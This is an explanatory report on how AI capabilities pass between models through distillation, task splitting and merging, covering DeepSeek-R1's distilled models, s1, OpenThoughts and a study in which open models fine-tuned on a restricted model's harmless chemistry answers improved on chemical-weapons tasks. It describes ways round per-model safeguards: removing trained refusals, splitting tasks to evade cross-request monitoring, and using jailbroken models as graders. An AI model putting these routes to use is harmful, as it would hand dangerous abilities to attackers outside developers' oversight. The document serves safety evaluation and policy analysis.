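# Capability transfer between AI models through distillation and model combination

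## What a safety evaluation tests and how abilities can pass to other models

In capability transfer, an ability passes from one AI model to another system. This happens when a developer trains a second model on text that the first one wrote, or when someone uses several models together on one task. Much of this is ordinary engineering. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes that AI companies routinely train smaller, cheaper versions of their own models on the original models' output.

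Transfer matters for safety because some models have abilities that could help people cause serious harm, such as attacking computer networks or making biological weapons. Developers test for these abilities before release and then block requests that would use them. Both steps usually cover one model at a time, and blocks on one model do not restrict a second system that has acquired the same ability.

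### Testing for dangerous abilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give someone serious help in causing harm. The simplest version is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored problems. In red-teaming, experts act as attackers and look for whatever harmful help they can get from the model. Uplift studies use human subjects. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, gives an example from biology. One group has a frontier model, a control group has only web search, and both attempt steps of a protocol for synthesising a pathogen. The gap between the groups' results is the uplift, which gives some indication of the model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools.

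The Forum also separates tests by when they happen and what they measure. A maximal capability evaluation measures the most a model can do, so testers run it before the developer adds safeguards. They may use any method that fits the threat they have in mind, such as further training, careful prompting, or extra software around the model. A safeguard evaluation is run after the developer has added safeguards such as refusal training, filters, and access rules. It measures how much of the harmful ability a user can still reach.

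Elicitation is the effort testers put into bringing out the most a model can do. Testers can easily do too little of it, which gives a falsely low result. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its public log of changes to its safety policy that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

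An evaluation score means little until someone decides which scores are cause for concern. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it covered. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger precautions. In the OpenAI policy that METR quotes, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives novices meaningfully more help towards creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

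A developer can therefore still release a model that crosses a threshold, but it has to argue that users cannot access the dangerous ability, rather than that the model lacks it. Developers can also rely on this argument when a test result is unclear. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

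### Why a developer may call a capable model safe

Claude Fable 5 is a clear example of this reasoning. Anthropic launched it in June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model. Anthropic treated that model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, though much less clearly than earlier models had. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

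Anthropic nonetheless presented Fable as a model it had made "safe for general use". Fable differs from Mythos in its classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for misuse. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic released Mythos, with its cyber safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

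The safeguards did fairly well in testing. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting round the safeguards. In Anthropic's cyber evaluations, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress, although nobody tried to evade them in those runs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short testing window. Anthropic says that preventing such jailbreaks altogether is probably impossible, and that it aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time. It has kept the arrangement since. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the safeguards as the reason the company can offer Fable to all users.

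Even if all of this works, concluding that the release is safe requires assuming that the model's abilities stay behind the safeguards. This is the single-model assumption, and safeguard evaluations do not test it. They measure whether a user can get something harmful out of Fable, but not what a user could make from the large amount of harmless material that Fable supplies by design. By Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to the weaker model, and in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos.

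The assumption also shapes the written policies. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its model's weights. One can stretch "using its products" to cover collecting outputs to train another model, but the person who eventually does the harm would be using somebody else's model and may never have had an account with the developer.

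Developers have taken some steps to address the problem. Fable 5's classifiers also screen for attempts to copy the model through its outputs, and Anthropic says it worries that near-frontier abilities could spread and reach the public without appropriate safeguards. The Forum recommends repeating safeguard tests when a model becomes part of a broader system. A filter may make copying harder, but it doesn't measure how much dangerous ability another system would gain if the copying succeeded, and nothing in the Forum's taxonomy is designed to measure this either.

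### Open weights and removable refusals

The assumption matters more because many models worth teaching have no safeguards of their own. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anthropic keeps its models' weights private, and customers use the models through a chat page or a programming interface (API), on servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and retrain the model.

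A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most means of controlling it. Classifiers and account checks are separate from the model, so a person who runs it on their own machines can leave them out. Refusals come with the download because the developer trained them into the weights, but the new owner can remove them by training the model on examples in which it complies, or by finding and suppressing the internal signal that accompanies refusal. Either method takes little data and computing power compared with building the model, since the model already has the knowledge and only its tendency to refuse has to be removed. The result is a permissive model, meaning one that rarely refuses.

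Permissive models are usually weaker, which has partly limited the danger. Open-weight models tend to reach a given ability some time after the best restricted ones, so a would-be attacker has had to choose between a strong model that refuses and a weaker one that helps. Transfer eases this tradeoff by giving the attacker some of the strong model's abilities through the weaker one.

### Three routes past the safeguards

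How abilities can pass to another model depends on what an outsider can get from the restricted model. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software then picks one. Most customers see only the resulting text, though some services have also returned probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens. The model's weights stay with the developer unless someone steals or leaks them.

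| Route | Access to the stronger model | Does the user still need that model afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on its text | Text outputs | No |
| Training to match its probabilities | Token probabilities | No |
| Using it with other models during a task | Text outputs while the task runs | Yes, until the task ends |
| Merging predictions | Token probabilities at every step | Yes |
| Merging weights | Weights | No |

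**Training on outputs.** Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The word's meaning has shifted since Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularized it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). In their procedure, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to all the possible answers, including the wrong ones. In their example, an image classifier shown a BMW should give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". A student that learns both probabilities learns something about which things resemble each other.

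People now mostly use "distillation" in a looser sense. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, calls the modern practice synthetic data, in which a developer collects text from a stronger model, usually through an API, and trains its own model to predict that text. The 2015 procedure requires information that the API does not expose, according to the article, so disputes about distillation from restricted models are about training on their text.

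The simplest way to learn from such text is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training in which the student learns to reproduce example answers. Olmo 3, an openly developed model, had an SFT dataset of 20 billion tokens, and Interconnects gives it as an example of the sort of dataset one could build from a teacher's outputs. The examples are often more useful if they include the teacher's reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer, because the student then also sees a way to reach the solution. Google used to show the reasoning traces of its Gemini models but later hid them, and Interconnects thinks fear of distillation is the likely reason.

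A teacher has less to do in reinforcement learning (RL), because the student must attempt tasks itself and training rewards good results. Interconnects gives this as a reason distillation has become harder now that the best models depend on RL at scale. A teacher can still grade the student's attempts, however, since grades are also text. SFT on a stronger model's answers doesn't always succeed either, and researchers have seen many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse.

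When distillation works, the student no longer needs the teacher. A developer that discovers someone is collecting its model's outputs can close the accounts to prevent further copying, but it cannot remove what the student has already learned. Anthropic considers distilled models unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is sound, because the student is trained on the teacher's text, which does not include the classifiers, and whoever trains the student chooses which answers go into the training data.

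**Using models together.** Someone can also divide a task between a permissive model and a restricted one without changing either, which is called task splitting. The permissive model handles the parts that the restricted model would refuse, and the restricted model handles the difficult parts that look innocent. The user needs an ordinary account and doesn't have to train a model.

The restricted model has to stay available until it has answered the last request, so its developer can cut off further answers by banning the account. The misuse is hard to notice, though, because each request, taken alone, may be one that the developer is happy to serve. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of business traffic on its most capable models, partly to defend against attacks that operate across many requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting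 and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the newer models' safeguards monitor usage across requests for patterns of misuse. Such monitoring covers only the restricted model's side of the exchange, because the permissive model runs on somebody else's computer.

Models can also be combined at a lower level than their text. One method mixes the probabilities that two or more models assign to the next token, for instance by averaging them, and picks a token from the result. The models need a common vocabulary or a way to translate between vocabularies, and all of them have to run at every step. Another method merges the models' weights, for instance by averaging them number by number, to produce a single new model that runs on its own. This generally requires models with the same architecture, and it tends to work best when they descend from the same original model.

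Neither method works on a restricted model that returns only text, unless its weights leak. Merging is therefore mostly a concern for open-weight models. When their developers run safety tests, they cannot know which other models people will later combine with theirs.

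## Training on reasoning traces: DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, together with six smaller models trained on text R1 generated. The smaller models learned from that text alone, and customers of a restricted model can collect the same kind of text if the service shows the reasoning. DeepSeek owned R1, so it did not have to bypass a restricted model's safeguards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the whole procedure and includes a comparison that helps separate R1's contribution from what a smaller model could have learned by itself.

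### How DeepSeek made the smaller models

R1 got most of its reasoning ability from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek started with V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model, gave it problems with checkable answers, and rewarded correct answers in the right format. It did not show the model how to reason. The main test was AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition. The first version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The finished R1, which also had some supervised fine-tuning, scored 79.8%. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not include them intentionally.

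DeepSeek then compiled 804,745 examples for SFT. About 600,000 came from an intermediate version of R1, which attempted each problem several times. DeepSeek kept only the correct, readable attempts. The remaining 200,000 or so covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and many came from an earlier model's training data. Three-quarters of all the examples were maths or code. The average example was about 5,400 tokens long, for a total of roughly 4.3 billion tokens.

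The students were four Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba and two Llama models from Meta, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained them on the examples for two or three passes and did no RL afterward, although it expected RL to improve them substantially. The 32-billion-parameter (32B) Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME, and the 70B Llama model scored 70.0%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a widely used model that did not reason at length, scored 9.3%.

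Even the 1.5B student scored 28.9%, but its results show how misleading a single benchmark can be. It beat GPT-4o at maths but scored far lower on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems (16.9% against 32.9%), and GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions (33.8% against 49.9%).

### Distillation compared with direct RL

To test whether the students would have done just as well without a teacher, DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of its 32B student, directly by RL for more than 10,000 steps on maths, code and science problems.

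| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B after direct RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B after SFT on R1's examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled model scored higher than the RL model on every test, by more than 25 points on AIME, and was probably much cheaper to train. DeepSeek does not report what the two runs cost, but its settings imply that the RL model wrote around 5 million answers during training, each up to 32,768 tokens long. The distilled model wrote none because it trained on 800,000 finished examples. Creating those examples took about 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price, while R1-Zero's RL run took 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000. Someone who trains on another developer's outputs pays for the examples but avoids the much larger cost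 of finding out how to produce them.

Small models may gain the most from distillation. DeepSeek's early attempts at RL on a 7B model and a 16B model did not meaningfully improve their AIME scores, because their answers became repetitive as they got longer. A later RL run on a different 7B model reached 22.3%, while the 7B student trained on R1's examples scored 55.5%.

The comparison covers only one RL recipe from early 2025, and a better one might have narrowed the gap. All six distilled models scored below R1 on AIME. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is an economical way to improve smaller models, but that surpassing the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more RL.

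### The two training objectives

DeepSeek's students learned by predicting the next token of the teacher's text. Training adjusts the student's weights to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_T}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the teacher's response to it, including the reasoning trace. $\mathcal{D}_T$ is the collection of such pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. The response has $|y|$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the student, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the token the teacher generated. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if that probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01.

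This method has a weakness. During training the student always continues the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own. It may make an early mistake that the teacher never makes, and then it has seen no examples of how to recover. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) describes this mismatch and contrasts the method with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the response and the teacher scores it. With a single teacher, the loss given in *Distill What You Trust* (2026) becomes:

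$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The prompts $x$ come from a collection $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is now the student's own response. $\pi_T$ is the teacher's probability distribution, and the dot stands for all possible next tokens. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the sum of $p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$ over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the student and teacher assign the same probabilities, and it grows large when the student assigns high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

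Developers often use a cheaper version that needs only one number from the teacher for each token. *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026) derives a score from the same divergence and uses it as a reward in RL:

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

A positive $A_t$ makes the student more likely to write that token again, and a negative one makes it less likely. If the student gave a token probability 0.3, $A_t$ is +1.1 when the teacher gives it 0.9 and −2.3 when the teacher gives it 0.03. RL on a maths problem usually gives one reward for the whole answer, so a score for every token is far more informative.

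An ordinary API permits the first objective, because SFT requires only text. It doesn't permit the second, which requires submitting the student's response and getting back the teacher's probability for each token in it. APIs that return probabilities at all usually give them only for a few likely tokens in the model's own answer. The second objective also requires the student and teacher to have matching tokens, as *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) states explicitly, although researchers have found ways to work across different vocabularies. An API does allow the teacher to grade responses in words, but this feedback is much coarser than token probabilities.

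### How little text can be enough

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used 1,000 examples, compared with DeepSeek's 800,000. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in maths, and sent them to Google's closed model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose API still returned its reasoning at the time. They removed badly formatted questions and those that two Qwen models could already solve. From the rest, they chose 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring ones with long reasoning traces.

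Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the thousand traces took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score rose to 56.7% when the researchers added the word "Wait" to the model's text to keep it from ending its reasoning early. Gemini scored 60.0%.

A common measure for results like this is performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the original gap between student and teacher that training closes:

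$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student after training} - \text{student before}}{\text{teacher} - \text{student before}}$$

The s1 scores give a PGR of 70%, or 90% with the "Wait" trick. These figures are imprecise because the test has only 30 problems. The student answered 8 correctly before fine-tuning, 15 after it, and 17 with the trick, while Gemini answered 18. A single lucky answer changes the PGR by 10 points.

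More surprisingly, only 53.6% of the traces reached a correct answer. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the reasoning process. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain, while training on 1,000 random examples did much worse than training on their selection. A thousand examples, almost half of them wrong, probably did not teach the student much new mathematics. More likely, it already had the mathematical knowledge and learned to work through problems at length and check its steps.

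The result of training on reasoning traces may depend heavily on what the student already knows. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) reports that the gains vary a lot between base models, and that students with 3B parameters or fewer do not consistently benefit from long traces and do better with shorter ones.

### The best teacher is not always the strongest model

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested whether the strongest model makes the best teacher, as part of more than 1,000 experiments on training data for reasoning. In each experiment they built a set of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7B Qwen model on it, and averaged its scores on eight maths, code and science benchmarks.

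They compared three teachers: R1, Alibaba's much smaller QwQ-32B, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. QwQ was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 was the stronger model overall and beat it by 23 points on JEEBench, a science test. When the teachers answered maths questions, the student averaged 44.2% with QwQ, 41.6% with R1 and 30.6% with Phi-4. When they answered code questions, the student scored 29.5% on code with QwQ and 0.5% with Phi-4. QwQ and the student both come from the Qwen family, which may have helped, but a related model is not guaranteed to be the best teacher.

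This makes transfer harder to predict from benchmark scores. A tester who wants to know how much a student could gain from a restricted model has to train the student and measure the gain. A poor result with one teacher is also weak evidence of what another would achieve.

Guha and colleagues also found that collecting up to 16 answers per question was a good way to enlarge a dataset. Filtering out answers that looked wrong didn't help, which fits the s1 result. Taking questions from one or two good sources worked better than mixing 16. They then scaled the recipe up to 1.2 million examples, with QwQ as the teacher, to train OpenThinker3-7B.

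OpenThinker3 scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, against 38.0% for DeepSeek's distilled 7B model. Its developers reported a larger lead on GPQA Diamond, 53.7% against 33.2%, but DeepSeek had reported 49.1% for its distilled model. Most of that lead may therefore come from differences in how the two groups ran the test. The lead on AIME 2025 is better evidence, since OpenThinker3's developers had not used that test in their earlier experiments.

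### Why imitation looked weaker in 2023

These results seem to contradict an influential earlier study. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5B to 13B parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mainly conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models' scores on benchmarks of general knowledge, factual recall and coding did not improve, and sometimes fell.

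The students had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did so 13% of the time before the training and 81% of the time after it. Nearly all of the trained model's answers had an authoritative tone, including wrong ones, and raters without expertise missed the errors.

Targeted training worked better even in the 2023 study. The researchers generated 6,000 question-and-answer pairs resembling Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, and trained the same models on them. ChatGPT scored 31 on this test. The 13B model started at 20, fell to 15 after training on the general conversations, and rose to 27 after training on the targeted examples. That is a PGR of 64%, not far below s1's. The study is better read as evidence against broad imitation of chat than as proof that abilities do not transfer.

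The later studies were also targeted, since they trained on maths and code and mostly tested the same subjects. They used stronger student models, and the one in s1 already solved 84% of MATH-500 before training on any traces. Gudibande and colleagues had said that closing the gap would require either far more data or more capable base models. The teacher's text had also changed from ordinary chat answers to long worked solutions.

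The amount of data does not explain the difference. Even at 10,000 tokens each, the thousand traces in s1 would add up to 10 million tokens, less than a tenth of the largest 2023 dataset. The later work also does not contradict part of the older finding. Neither DeepSeek's evaluation of its distilled models nor the one in s1 includes a test of plain factual recall, so the results give little reason to think that a few traces can teach a student model facts it never learned. This could matter a good deal for weapons, where an attacker may lack specific knowledge rather than reasoning ability.

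### Several teachers and agent traces

By 2026 developers were using on-policy distillation to combine their own models. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a developer trains a separate specialist model for each area, such as maths or coding. A single student model then responds to prompts from all the areas, and the matching specialist scores the tokens in each response. Once trained, the student runs without the specialists. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which uses the method for medical risk assessment, credits it to Ma and colleagues.

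*Motif 3* (2026) describes a version with seven specialists. The developer switched off rewards for correct answers at this stage, so the student learned only from the specialists' scores, with each specialist supplying a single log-probability per token. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes the same shortcut with specialists in four areas. According to *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation*, the student must already be fairly capable for the method to work. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* warns that the gains can be uneven across abilities.

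Someone with only an API account can't use this technique on a restricted model, for the reasons given above. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its probabilities, so the technique is more likely to spread abilities between open-weight models than to copy them from a restricted one. An ability that reached one open-weight model through text could then pass to others by this more efficient method.

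Almost all of DeepSeek's 2025 examples were a single question and answer, while many newer datasets record agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task over many steps. According to *CoTrace* (2026), developers usually let a model attempt tasks in a working software environment, check the results automatically, and train on the successful runs. RL sometimes follows.

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports 39.4 billion tokens of agent traces in one open training recipe, about nine times the size of DeepSeek's set. Nearly half of the 859,176 runs in an early snapshot had more than ten model turns. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) also extended the OpenThoughts project to agent traces in *OpenThoughts-Agent*. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), however, training on agent traces alone made a model worse at its tasks, and mixing in general examples gave much better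 results.

Which models can serve as teachers still depends partly on access to their reasoning. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports that one project on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 had 452 teacher traces in its final set of 1,824. All 452 came from outside models that return their reasoning text, including DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. If a developer hides a model's reasoning, people who respect that restriction can't use the model as this kind of teacher.

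### Whether distillation matters less as RL grows

Nathan Lambert, the researcher behind the Interconnects newsletter, thinks people now overrate distillation. His *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026) responds to the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who argued that distillation now happens during RL and is becoming more important. Lambert replies that Chinese developers do not use the strongest restricted models as teachers during RL, because using a model like Claude Fable that way would cost too much and grading by a model is too messy to give a large benefit.

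Lambert thinks the teacher matters mainly at the start, when SFT on about a million prompts gives a model its first reasoning habits. The developer then spends a long time generating and filtering more data and running extensive RL. SFT accounted for most of the improvement over the base model when developers did little RL, but RL now accounts for much more of it. Lambert also cites the OpenThoughts finding that a smaller open model is often the best teacher, which suggests that a developer may not need outputs from Claude or GPT at all.

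This is informed opinion, and Lambert does not offer an experiment comparing the full process with and without a restricted teacher. The argument also concerns SFT's share of the final performance, which shrinks as a developer adds more RL, even if the teacher's text helps as much as before. A small share does not mean that the developer could have skipped SFT. RL can fail when the starting model is too weak, as it did in DeepSeek's early trials with small models, and SFT on a teacher's text is one way to strengthen such a model.

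Lambert makes an exception for new domains where the leading developers are far ahead. He thinks distillation is probably very useful when a model moves into such a domain, and gives a benchmark of research-level physics as an example. This exception is especially relevant to safety because it would cover a dangerous ability that only restricted models have. A small group of attackers also differs from a Chinese AI company because it may have no budget for large-scale RL and may stop after SFT. For such a group, DeepSeek's distilled models and s1 are probably a better guide than the training of a new frontier model.

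### What the studies tested for safety

None of the gains described here were in a dangerous ability. DeepSeek's safety tests measured how often R1 gave unsafe answers, and the results don't cover the six students. Without an external filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions in DeepSeek's own test set, and to 85.9% when the testers added jailbreak prompts. These figures don't measure how useful the unsafe answers would be, though DeepSeek acknowledges that better reasoning makes harmful plans more workable.

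The other studies leave the same gap. Muennighoff and colleagues tested maths and science. Guha and colleagues include a safety analysis, but the safety benchmarks they cite, such as HarmBench and XSTest, measure whether a model refuses. Gudibande and colleagues measured toxic language and found less of it after training, because the students had copied ChatGPT's caution along with its style. A person who wanted a harmful student could leave the cautious answers out of the training data.

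The closest thing to relevant evidence is a result on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark that includes graduate-level chemistry and biology. Training on the thousand traces in s1 raised the student's score from 49.0% to 56.6%, even though most of the questions the researchers had collected were about maths. This suggests that reasoning learned in one field can help in another. But answering exam questions is very different from guiding someone through a laboratory procedure. To find out whether harmless text improves a model at a harmful task, researchers have to train a student on the text and test it on that task.

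## Fine-tuning an open model on a restricted model's harmless answers

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) asked a restricted model ordinary chemistry questions, trained open-weight models on its answers, and tested those models on chemical weapons tasks. In the main experiment, fine-tuning closed 38.8% of the performance gap between the best open-weight model and the restricted model, even though the researchers had screened the training data to keep only harmless chemistry.

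The team came from Anthropic, which made the restricted model; Scale AI, a data company; and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They told model developers about the results before publishing and left out dangerous details.

### Students, teacher and tasks

The students were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemma 2 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. The researchers used a permissive version of each. This matters because a model that refused before training and answered afterward would seem to have gained an ability when it had only stopped refusing.

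The teacher was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. It answered 5,000 questions about making harmless organic (carbon-based) compounds. Most chemical weapons are also organic, so the questions covered related chemistry without involving weapons. The answers totaled 9.7 million tokens, compared with roughly 4.3 billion in DeepSeek's training set for its distilled models.

The researchers kept the data harmless to find out what harmless text could do by itself, though a real attacker would have no reason to do so. They had a model rate each compound three times for its possible use in weapons, on a scale from 1 to 5, and dropped any compound that averaged above 2. A model's ratings can be wrong, but this filter makes it unlikely that the students improved because of dangerous answers it missed.

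The researchers tested the models on eight tasks that Sharma and colleagues had used to evaluate Anthropic's classifiers. The tasks require a model to write instructions for several stages of producing and handling chemical weapons. The researchers used a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same tasks as the upper end of the gap.

### Grading procedures that nobody could try

The researchers couldn't test the instructions in a laboratory, so they graded the text. They used two grading methods, which gave considerably different results.

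Rubric grading scores an answer by how many keywords it contains. To choose the keywords for each task, Sharma and colleagues had generated many good answers with a version of Claude 3.6 Sonnet that does not refuse, then picked out technical terms and values that often appeared in them. A serious error does not lower the score if it concerns something that isn't on the list, and an answer with steps in an impossible order can still get full marks.

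Kaunismaa and colleagues therefore developed anchored comparison. They split each task into three or four subgoals and collected reference answers, or anchors, from jailbroken versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. A jailbroken Gemini 2.5 Pro acts as the judge and scores the tested answer and an anchor on each subgoal. The grade is the average difference between the two scores, shifted onto a scale from 0 to 8, where 4 means the answer is as good as the anchors. The anchors don't have to be correct, since they only provide a fixed point of comparison.

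The researchers checked both methods in three ways.

| Check | Anchored comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human experts on the better of two answers | 88% | 75% |
| Planted mistakes that lowered the score | 50.9% | 10.5% |
| Score of published procedures for ordinary chemicals | 4.6 out of 8 | about 40% of keywords |
| Score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same chemicals | 2.6 out of 8 | 82% of keywords |
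| Score of Llama 3.3 70B on the same chemicals | 0.8 out of 8 | about 40% of keywords |

The experts, who specialised in chemical weapons, compared 120 pairs of answers drawn from four of the eight tasks. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched their choices 72% of the time. The rubric matched them 75% of the time, a difference of only about four pairs. Anchored comparison did clearly better. The experts also rated 72% of the judge's explanations at least 4 out of 5 for usefulness and accuracy.

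To plant the mistakes, the researchers had GPT-4.1 alter good answers in realistic ways, such as changing a temperature or moving a step. Anchored comparison caught five times as many of these mistakes as the rubric but still missed about half, which is a serious weakness because one wrong detail in this field can ruin a whole procedure.

The strongest evidence against the rubric is its ranking of published procedures. They came from a journal whose contents experts vet, yet the rubric ranked them level with Llama's answers and far below Claude's. The rubrics' keywords came from a frontier model's answers, so answers that resemble such a model's score higher. A student trained on Claude's text could pick up many of those keywords without understanding the chemistry any better. The rubric does show a larger gain for Llama 3.3 70B, 61.5% against 38.8% under anchored comparison, and the lower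 figure is more believable. Some of the anchors are Claude's answers too, but anchored comparison still ranked the published procedures well above Claude's, so its scores can't depend on resemblance alone.

Both methods favour longer answers, so the researchers instructed all the models to write about 6,200 characters and discarded answers that were much longer or shorter. Without that control, the main result would be hard to trust. On the task where length mattered most for Llama, an extra 1,000 characters added 0.14 points, which the researchers equate with about 11% of the gap. At that rate, a student would seem to close about 44% of the gap just by lengthening its answers from 4,000 to 8,000 characters.

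### Averaging the performance gap recovered

Performance gap recovered, the measure applied above to s1's mathematics scores, needs an extra step when a test has several tasks. Kaunismaa and colleagues calculate the PGR for each task $i$ and then take the plain average (APGR) over all $K$ tasks:

$$\text{APGR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\text{PGR}_i$$

An invented example with three tasks shows how this works.

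| Task | Weak model | After fine-tuning | Strong model | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 50% |
| B | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 120% |
| C | 1.0 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 10% |

On task A the student gained 1 point of a possible 2. On task B it overtook the strong model, so its PGR is above 100%. The average PGR across the three tasks is 60%, but the student gained only 1.9 points in total, which is 35% of the 5.5 points in the three gaps combined. Task B raises the average because its gap is so small that a modest gain produces a high PGR.

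The researchers partly guard against this by dropping any task on which the strong model's lead is less than four standard errors (a standard error is the amount by which the measured lead would typically vary by chance). This ensures a gap on every task they count, but the gap may still be small. It also means that an average may cover fewer than all eight tasks.

The gap was small in raw points. If 0.14 points is about 11% of the gap, the whole gap is around 1.3 points on the 8-point scale, and closing 38.8% of it means a gain of roughly half a point.

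### The main result and its two controls

Llama 3.3 70B gained the most under anchored comparison, at 38.8%, and the smallest student, Llama 3.1 8B, gained the least, at 24.7%. Larger students may benefit more, but the pattern isn't consistent, since Gemma 2 27B gained the least under the rubric, at 34.2%.

A student might improve from training on any chemistry text, even without a strong teacher. To test this, the researchers repeated the procedure with each open model writing its own questions and answers, which gave datasets of 7.1 to 8.9 million tokens. They also trained the models on 14 million tokens of open chemistry textbooks, from high school to undergraduate level. Under anchored comparison, both controls produced small gains or made the model worse.

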